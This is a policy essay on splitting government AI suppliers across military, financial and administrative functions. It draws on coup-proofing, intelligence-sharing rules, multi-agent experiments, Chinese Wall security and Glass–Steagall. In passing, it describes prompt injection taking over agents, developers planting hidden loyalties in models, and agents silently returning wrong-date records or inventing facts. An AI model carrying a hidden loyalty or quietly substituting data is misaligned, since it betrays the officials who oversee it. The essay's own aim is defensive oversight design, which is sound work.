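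Armies tend to fight worse when their rulers guard against coups. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country did to prevent coups relative to its opponent, the less effective it was in battle. They argue that these measures weaken soldiers' leadership and initiative and make it harder to coordinate units. Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) by comparing armies in the Vietnam War and the Iran–Iraq War. Iraqi units fought much better late in their war, after Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls over promotion, training and command.

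*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that duplicate institutions, limits on communication between branches, and promotion for loyalty greatly reduce what a state gets for its military spending. Buying AI models from several companies also involves duplication, since each extra developer's models need their own testing and support. It involves nothing comparable to promotion for loyalty, and limits on communication matter only if the army stops its systems from sharing data. The Pentagon already runs several developers' models on Maven.

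Partition would avoid most of these battlefield losses, because the whole army would use one developer's AI systems. Coordination problems would arise instead when the army worked with the treasury or the tax office, which happens less often and is usually less urgent.

### The wall between investigators

Before September 2001, the US Justice Department limited what FBI agents on intelligence cases could tell prosecutors and agents on criminal cases. The limits, known as "the wall", protected people's rights. Intelligence surveillance required less evidence of a crime than an ordinary wiretap, so prosecutors might otherwise have used it to get around the stricter rules.

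*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes how the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations hindered an FBI search before the attacks. The Justice Department's 1995 procedures allowed a good deal of sharing, but officials soon came to believe that they were much stricter. In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member who had entered the country in July. An agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases, though the Commission concluded that the rules would have allowed it. The FBI instead gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

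The 9/11 Commission thought that detaining al-Mihdhar and a companion could have derailed the plot, and recommended much wider sharing of intelligence. Wider sharing also exposed more material to leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the State Department shared with the military, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department then cut the military network off from its cable database.

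These cases show that people may apply a rule of separation far more strictly than its drafters intended. They leave open whether the wall did more harm than good, because nobody can count the leaks it prevented. Partition differs from the wall in that it separates developers rather than information, so two developers' models can exchange any file the law allows. But staff who hear only that the military and tax systems must be "separate" might still refuse lawful requests, as the FBI analyst did.

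### Several agents on one task

Experiments with AI agents give more precise figures, although most split a task among agents from the same developer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. It compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, using the same tools, instructions and computing limits. The table gives average success rates. Some of the lowest team scores are approximate.

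| Work | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. Planning does not divide this way because each step depends on the one before. In one Minecraft task, a single agent crafted a piece of wall in three steps. A team split the same task among three agents, one to look up the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary.

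Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent and used between 58% and 515% more tokens. They also estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task. Newer models are much better, so a single agent may now exceed that level on more government work. However, the formula behind the estimate explains well under half of the variation in results.

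Where teams do win, it may be only because they use more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below systems without communication that sampled several answers or had the same budget. In one of these studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a model's single answer (67%) but worse than a simple vote over five separate answers (74.7%).

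Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents who all start with the same information cannot add any by talking to each other. Government departments differ because each has records the others lack. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this by giving each of two agents half of the information and letting them exchange messages. In one puzzle, the agents had to schedule meetings across time zones, and each knew when half of the participants were free.

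Across 32 puzzles and 11 models from seven companies, pairs of agents that each held half the information scored 28% lower than a single agent with all of it. When Sun and colleagues gave one agent both halves without merging them, it kept between 93% and 99% of its full score, so most of the loss came from the conversation between agents. Agents invented facts, failed to ask for what they needed, or accepted their partner's answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these faults recovered about 38% of the loss.

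Better models also lost less of their score. The weakest lost about half, while two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for one copy that had everything. Sun and colleagues then paired three strong models with one weak OpenAI model.

| Strong model | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
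| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.72–0.73 |

Two copies of the weak model scored only 0.35, so the strong partner made up for much of the weak one's shortcomings. Pairs from different developers did not do visibly worse than the OpenAI pair, though three pairings are too few to rule out a small penalty. This suggests that using a weak model in the tax office would harm its joint work with the treasury more than using a model from a different developer would.

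Splitting work can also help when a task is long enough for a single agent to lose track. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measures this decline and the overhead of handoffs on a ledger-reconciliation task, and uses both to calculate when a chain of agents doing five steps each should begin to outperform a single agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that using several agents is easiest to justify where their permissions, models or institutional owners really differ. Agents working for an army and a tax office fit that description better than the agents in most of these experiments.

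### Restricting what each agent can do

Privilege separation limits what each part of an AI system can see and do, so that a malicious email or web page cannot take over the whole system. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a design called CaMeL, in which one model plans the task from the user's request without seeing outside material, and another reads that material but cannot use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

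The loss in performance was larger in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on teams of agents. It used 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

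In a separate test, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided a single agent's tools among two to four specialists without adding these protections. The success rate was 71.7% with the specialists and 71.0% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. Dividing the work therefore had no measurable effect on success, while restricting the information available to the planning model reduced it substantially.

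Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a specialist could not find records for the requested dates, so it returned records for nearby dates, and the plan continued unchanged. In a benefits office, the same fault could lead to June payments based on May claims.

Other designs recover some of the loss. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that strictly enforcing limits on what agents could delegate caused a loss of 13.9 percentage points, while an interactive version caused a loss of 8.6 points. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that suggests permitted ways for a blocked agent to continue. The system completed 176 to 180 of 200 office tasks, depending on the model. Without the suggestions, one model's success rate fell from 88% to 35%. A government that blocks an agent from a record should therefore also give it an approved way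 to get an answer.

Secrecy restrictions can also spread through a system until they block harmless work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule under which an agent that touches secret data must treat everything it produces afterwards as secret. A smaller share of work became secret when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. This favours keeping classified military work away from the agents that handle benefits. However, more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how the restrictions spread but not how real agents would respond to them.

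A government would face these costs even if it bought all its AI from one developer, because they come from controlling what agents can do. They count against partition only if partition leads the government to add more of these controls.

### The second-best model

If each developer may serve only one function, the other two functions can't use the best developer's model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives an idea of how much capability they might lose. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

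Suppose each function had 1,000 projects like these, and the third developer's model also met the professional standard on 21% of them. If all three functions used Fable 5.2, 1,239 projects would meet the standard. If each function used a different developer's model, 413 would meet it in one function and 210 in each of the other two. That makes 833 in total, about a third fewer.

The gap between the two companies also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% too, so a government could suffer the same loss by choosing the wrong model from the best developer. OpenAI already has a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. A model that is second best now can therefore complete far more of them than the best one could a year earlier.

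That helps a tax office more than an army, which has to compete with other armies. A five-year partition could leave the army with a developer that fell behind in the first year. A government could reassign the developers whenever their ranking changed, but it would have to keep paying to move work between models, and each move would expose another function to a developer's possible faults.

### Repeated approvals and more ways in

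Each additional developer needs security vetting, and each function has to check that a model can do the function's work. The table shows how many of these steps are needed, assuming every function tests each model it uses and each developer releases four major versions a year.

| Arrangement | Developers to vet | Approvals by function | Tests of new versions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer everywhere | 1 | 3 | 12 |
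| Partition among three developers | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| The same three developers in every function | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Partition with two developers per function | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Diversification is the least efficient arrangement here because three developers that each work in three functions need nine approvals. A shared platform such as USAi can reduce the repetition, but some repetition is useful because a model that works well on tax records may fail on military ones.

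Using more developers also gives attackers more employees to bribe, more update systems to break into and more connections between systems to exploit. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that securing each agent separately did not fully secure the team, so a government would have to test the connections as well as the models. The problem is probably larger for diversification than for separation, because under diversification an attack on any one developer can reach every function.

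### Which costs diversification avoids

The table ranks the costs by how much better diversification avoids them than partition does. The ranking applies if the government diversifies by using the same three developers in every function.

| Rank | Cost | Under partition | Under diversification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using a weaker model | Two of the three functions cannot use the best developer | Every function can use it |
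| 2 | Replacing a developer that fails or withdraws | The function has to start with a new one, and leaving Claude took the Pentagon more than six months | A tested spare can take over the most important work |
| 3 | Passing work between functions | The models may differ in ability | Both sides can use the same model, but still have to exchange information |
| 4 | Paying towards training | Small for a government if its developers have many other customers | The same |
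| 5 | Restricting what agents can see and do | Depends on the controls | The same |
| 6 | Coordinating several models within a function | Mostly absent | Present if the models work together or check each other |
| 7 | More ways in for attackers | A compromised developer directly affects one function | It affects all three |
| 8 | Approving and testing models | Three approvals | Nine approvals |

Diversification does better in the first three rows and partition in the last three. The weaker model comes first because it affects a function's work every day, while the function needs a replacement only when a developer fails or leaves. A government that expects more disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could reasonably put replacement first, especially for work such as paying pensions, where several developers' models may already be good enough but a long interruption would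 do serious harm.

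## How could separation be written into rules and checked?

A ministry's promise to keep its AI systems separate means little unless a rule defines "separate" and somebody can check that it is followed. Computer scientists have written precise rules for separation since the 1970s, and American law has tried to keep whole lines of work apart in banking and policing. The technical rules are fairly easy to apply to AI developers, but people have long found ways around the legal ones.

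### Two keys and certified steps

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, separation of privilege, requires two keys to open a lock, each held by a different person, program or organisation, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

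Another of their principles, least common mechanism, is that users should depend on as little shared machinery as possible. A mistake in the shared part can harm everyone, and every user has to be satisfied that it is safe. A single general-purpose model that runs in an army, a treasury and a tax office is a very large shared mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed exceptions to their principles but thought a design that broke one needed careful review.

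David Clark and David Wilson compared commercial and military security in 1987 and were more concerned with false records than with leaks. In their scheme, people can change the accounts only through certified programs, such as one that records a payment and reduces the balance by the same amount. The person who certifies a program may not run it. The computer also checks each combination of user, program and file, a rule that Brewer and Nash summarise in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

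In a benefits office, an AI agent could then propose a payment but change the ledger only through a certified payment program. By extension, a developer could supply a new version of its model but not approve its release.

### The Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash turned a rule for financial analysts into mathematics. An analyst who has seen one oil company's plans should not advise its rival, though advising a bank is fine. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file only if one of these is true:

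- The file is in the same dataset as a file the analyst has already opened.
- The file belongs to a class in which the analyst has opened nothing.

In symbols, let *x* be a file's class and *y* its dataset. The analyst may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* opened earlier, *x*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>r</sub> or *y*<sub>c</sub> = *y*<sub>r</sub>.

The rule can be applied to AI by treating each developer as an analyst and putting the military, financial and administrative functions in one class. Suppose Company A starts with no customers and makes four requests in this order.

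| Company A wants to serve | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The army | Allowed | It has no earlier customers |
| The navy | Allowed | Same function as the army |
| A supermarket chain | Allowed | Outside the class of state functions |
| The tax office | Refused | Same class as the army, different function |

Had Company A gone to the tax office first, the rule would have closed the army to it instead.

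Brewer and Nash prove that a class of three datasets, each from a competing company, needs at least three analysts. It may need more, because analysts choose freely and several may pick the same company, leaving nobody for one of its rivals. AI developers might all pick the army if it paid best, so a government would probably have to assign each developer to a function.

The original rule also counts past clients permanently, since an analyst cannot unlearn a client's plans. But a developer loses most of its control over an office once that office switches off its model, so a rule for AI could count only current customers. That would make the rule easier to introduce, because most leading American developers have already served two or three functions and would break the original rule as soon as it took effect.

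Information can also cross the wall indirectly. Suppose Company A serves the army, Company B serves the tax office, and both companies' models use the same fraud database. If Company A's model copies an army file into the database, Company B's model can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone to write to one dataset if they can read sensitive files in another.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that under Brewer and Nash's rules a consultant with two clients could write nothing. He blamed Brewer and Nash for treating a person and the programs that person runs as the same thing. In his version, a consultant may work for both a bank and an oil company, but each running program may handle only one client's data.

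A government would have to make the same choice about AI. If the rule binds each running copy of a model, Company A can serve both the army and the tax office as long as no copy handles both sets of records. This keeps the files apart, but a secret loyalty would be present in every copy. Sandhu accepted that limits on programs cannot stop a dishonest consultant, who can pass on secrets by telephone. Similarly, limits on copies cannot stop an executive from planting a loyalty in the model, so a rule against secret loyalties has to bind the developer.

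### Banks and securities firms

The Glass–Steagall Act usually refers to four sections of a 1933 US law that separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. At first the separation was strict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016), J.P. Morgan did both kinds of business and had to split into two firms with separate boards and managers. The securities firm became Morgan Stanley.

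One section of the Glass-Steagall Act barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities. The Federal Reserve later decided that a bank's sister company was not principally engaged in securities if the restricted kinds of securities business brought in only a small share of its revenue. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the limit began at 5% and rose to 10% for all such companies in September 1989. The most active companies were soon close to the new limit, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*. The Federal Reserve raised the limit to 25% in 1996, and Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999.

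Competition caused much of this erosion. Securities firms offered savers better returns than the law let banks pay, so banks asked their regulators for permission to compete, and courts mostly accepted the regulators' reasons for granting it. An AI developer confined to one function would have a similar reason to ask for exceptions, and agencies that wanted its model would probably support the request.

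It is unclear how much the split achieved. Bank runs declined after 1933, but the same law created deposit insurance, which may explain the decline better. Canada never split its banks this way, and its financial system was more stable in both the 1930s and the 2008 crisis. People still disagree about whether the 1999 repeal contributed to that crisis.

The Act did not limit how large either kind of bank could grow. A partition of AI developers would have the same gap, since it would keep the army's developer out of the tax office but would not stop it from taking over the whole army.

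### Soldiers and police

The Posse Comitatus Act has restricted the army's role in enforcing civilian law since 1878. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) found only a handful of known prosecutions and concluded that compliance usually depends on the military's own restraint.

That restraint was tested in June 2025, when the Trump administration sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 marines to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened. At an early army briefing, everyone agreed that the troops could not do police work. The training slides listed twelve forbidden activities, but the Defense Department told the troops orally that four of them, including crowd control and traffic control,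 fell under an exception for protecting federal staff, property and functions.

An army representative also coached other agencies to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance", in their requests for troops. The troops had learned to report violations, but the court knew of no reports.

The judge ruled in September 2025 that the deployment had broken the Act. An appeals court paused his order (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*). In October 2026 the appeals court found, on a separate question, that the president had probably acted illegally when he took control of the Guard. The deployment had ended months earlier (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

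The Act also has a large gap because it covers only federal forces. National Guard members usually answer to a state governor, so they can do police work if state law permits (Brennan Center, *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*). Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), a summary of a meeting of legal experts, reports that missions in Memphis and New Orleans continued on this basis and that domestic deployments had very little oversight.

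Officials could evade a rule on AI in the same ways. They could rename tax enforcement "fraud protection" and classify it under a different function, or buy a barred developer's model through an integrator. A rule should therefore define each function by what the system does, and apply to the developer of the underlying model even when another company signs the contract. It should also recognise exceptions only if they are written down and copied to someone outside the department.

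### Five possible rules

A government could combine several of these rules. Most are illustrations, and the last column shows where somebody has proposed something similar.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | How to evade it | Proposed or illustration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer may serve two functions | One disloyal developer reaches every function | Sell through an integrator or reclassify the task | Illustration |
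| No developer may exceed a set share of a function | One developer controls most of a function | Sell through subsidiaries, or hold a small share that everything else needs | Illustration; Forethought wants several military suppliers but sets no percentage |
| Every essential task has a tested fallback | An outage, a withdrawn model or a known fault | Sign a second contract but never use it | The ECB recommends fallbacks for financial firms; a rule for all three functions is an illustration |
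| Each function has its own weights and keys | An intruder or bad update spreads between functions | Let one contractor hold all the keys | Illustration |
| Actions that cross functions need separate approval | One system misuses another function's money, records or weapons | Approve requests in bulk | Forethought proposes joint approval for autonomous weapons; the wider rule is an illustration |

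The ban applies the Chinese Wall rule to developers. An official would need to decide borderline cases such as refund fraud, and each function would need a second approved developer to avoid relying on a single supplier.

A cap on each developer's share of each function would keep several suppliers in each, but one developer could still reach the cap in all three. The right level depends on the work, and should be much lower for armed drones than for benefit letters. Judging by what happened under Glass–Steagall, developers would grow to the limit and then ask for a higher one. If the law fixed the cap, regulators could not raise it on their own, but they also could not quickly correct a bad one.

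To test the fallback, the rule could require each function to run its essential tasks on the second developer's model for one working day every three months. Staff would find missing data connections before an emergency, and an auditor could count how many tasks they completed. The Pentagon would have failed this test in 2025, when it had four developers under contract but only one on its classified networks.

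Each office would use its own digital key to approve updates to its AI model. A digital key is a secret number used to sign a file so that a computer can confirm who approved it. The developer would sign each new version of the model to prove that it was genuine, and the tax office, for example, would sign it to accept it. The tax office's computers would load only versions with both signatures. Someone who stole the army's key could not use it to change the tax office's model. However, the army and the tax office might both unknowingly approve a model with a hidden loyalty built in by its developer.

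A rule requiring "separate weights" would also need to define the term, including whether two versions of one model count as separate. They should not if the concern is secret loyalties, because a loyalty may survive extra training.

Separate approval works even if every function uses the same developer. For example, if a benefits agent asks the army to use its surveillance data to locate a claimant, an army official would have to approve the request and record the reason. Officials who receive thousands of requests a day will approve them without reading them, so the rule should cover only requests that involve force, large payments or whole files. Of the five rules, this one could do the most to slow a leader who gives unlawful orders, provided the leader cannot dismiss an official who refuses.

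### Measuring who could stop everything

Regulators often measure concentration by market share, which can miss a developer that does a small but necessary job in every function. Suppose each function has ten essential tasks of equal cost. In every function, Company A's model does two tasks and eight other suppliers do one each, with a different eight in each function.

Company A has 20% of each function, and eight other suppliers, different for each function, have 10% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each function is 20² + 8 × 10² = 1,200, well below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. If an auditor pools the three functions, the index falls to about 667, because each of the other 24 suppliers then has only 3.3% of the total. On these figures, the government seems to have plenty of competition among its suppliers.

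But other tasks can't proceed until Company A's tasks are done. The company's model sorts the army's requests for fuel and parts, checks the treasury's payments for fraud, and confirms the identity of people who claim benefits.

| Function | Tasks Company A's model does | Other tasks that wait for them | Tasks that stop without Company A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 2 | 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Financial | 2 | 8 | 10 of 10 |
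| Administrative | 2 | 7 | 9 of 10 |

With a fifth of the work, Company A could stop at least 80% of every function.

An auditor could find this by listing each function's essential tasks, the model and developer behind each task, and the other tasks that depend on it. The auditor would then remove one developer at a time on paper and count how many tasks would stop after an hour, a day and a month. The lowest of a developer's percentages across the three functions is the share of tasks it could stop in all of them at once. That share is 80% for Company A, and under a strict partition it would be zero for every developer.

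The auditor should report all three percentages, because the lowest can be misleading on its own. If the treasury had a tested fallback for Company A's two tasks, Company A could stop none of the treasury's work and its lowest percentage would fall to zero, even though it could still stop most of the army's work and most of the benefits office's.

A developer's model could do its work dishonestly instead of stopping, so the auditor would also need to count the decisions it can complete before a person, an ordinary program or another developer's model checks them.

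Both counts are illustrations. The registers that EU financial firms keep would supply part of the information, and an auditor could repeat the counts for cloud providers and integrators. In the military, the auditor would need a security clearance and should answer to the legislature, not the department.

### Which model is it?

These counts are reliable only if the auditor knows which model each product uses. If an agency runs its own copy, the auditor can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the agency sees only the model's answers.

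An auditor could test a product by sending several thousand difficult questions both to it and to the model it is supposed to contain. Many identical mistakes would suggest that the product uses that model or a closely related one. Different mistakes would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the supplier's prompt and filters also affect the answers. Inspecting the supplier's servers would be more reliable, but the contract would have to allow it.

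Two models with different names may also share an ancestor. Training usually starts from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models started separately. The test calculates how likely their similarity would be if they had. Across all 210 pairs of 21 public models, it identified every related pair, and it still worked after extensive further training. Another version is designed to work when somebody has altered the weights to hide the relationship, and it can show which parts the models share.

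Developers can also train a new model on an older one's answers (distillation), so the two models may behave alike without sharing weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a score that, on their small test models, separated a model's true descendants from distilled and unrelated models without error. The score also correctly classified ten public Llama 2-type models, three as related and seven as unrelated.

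Both methods need the weights, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep secret for their leading models. A trusted inspector would have to be allowed to run the test on the developer's premises. Thakur and Khoury's score also requires models with compatible designs.

A result of "unrelated" is only partly reassuring, because shared training data or distillation can still give two models the same mistakes. A ministry would also have to compare the two models' errors on its own cases and ask each developer whether it had trained its model on another model's answers.

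### Who can change it?

An auditor also has to find out who can replace a model after the tests. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with an invented user, O'Hara, and a file. The list of people with access is not enough to show whether O'Hara could open the file, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or to change who is allowed to change it.

Suppose only the tax office's head of systems is authorized to install a new model, but the integrator can reset that official's password and the cloud provider can reset the integrator's. All three can then change the model. If the cloud provider has similar access to the army's system, it can change both models, even though the tax office and the army use different developers. The auditor should follow each chain of access to its end and look for people or companies that appear in more than one function's chain.

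The auditor could then ask one party to install a harmless update alone. The attempt should fail if the office really requires two keys. The same test should cover changes to the model's prompt and list of tools, since a new instruction can redirect an agent without changing its weights.

Urgent security fixes are the hardest case, because waiting for a second signature could leave a known flaw unfixed. An office could allow one official to install such a fix alone if the permission expired within a few days and the system automatically sent the auditor a record.
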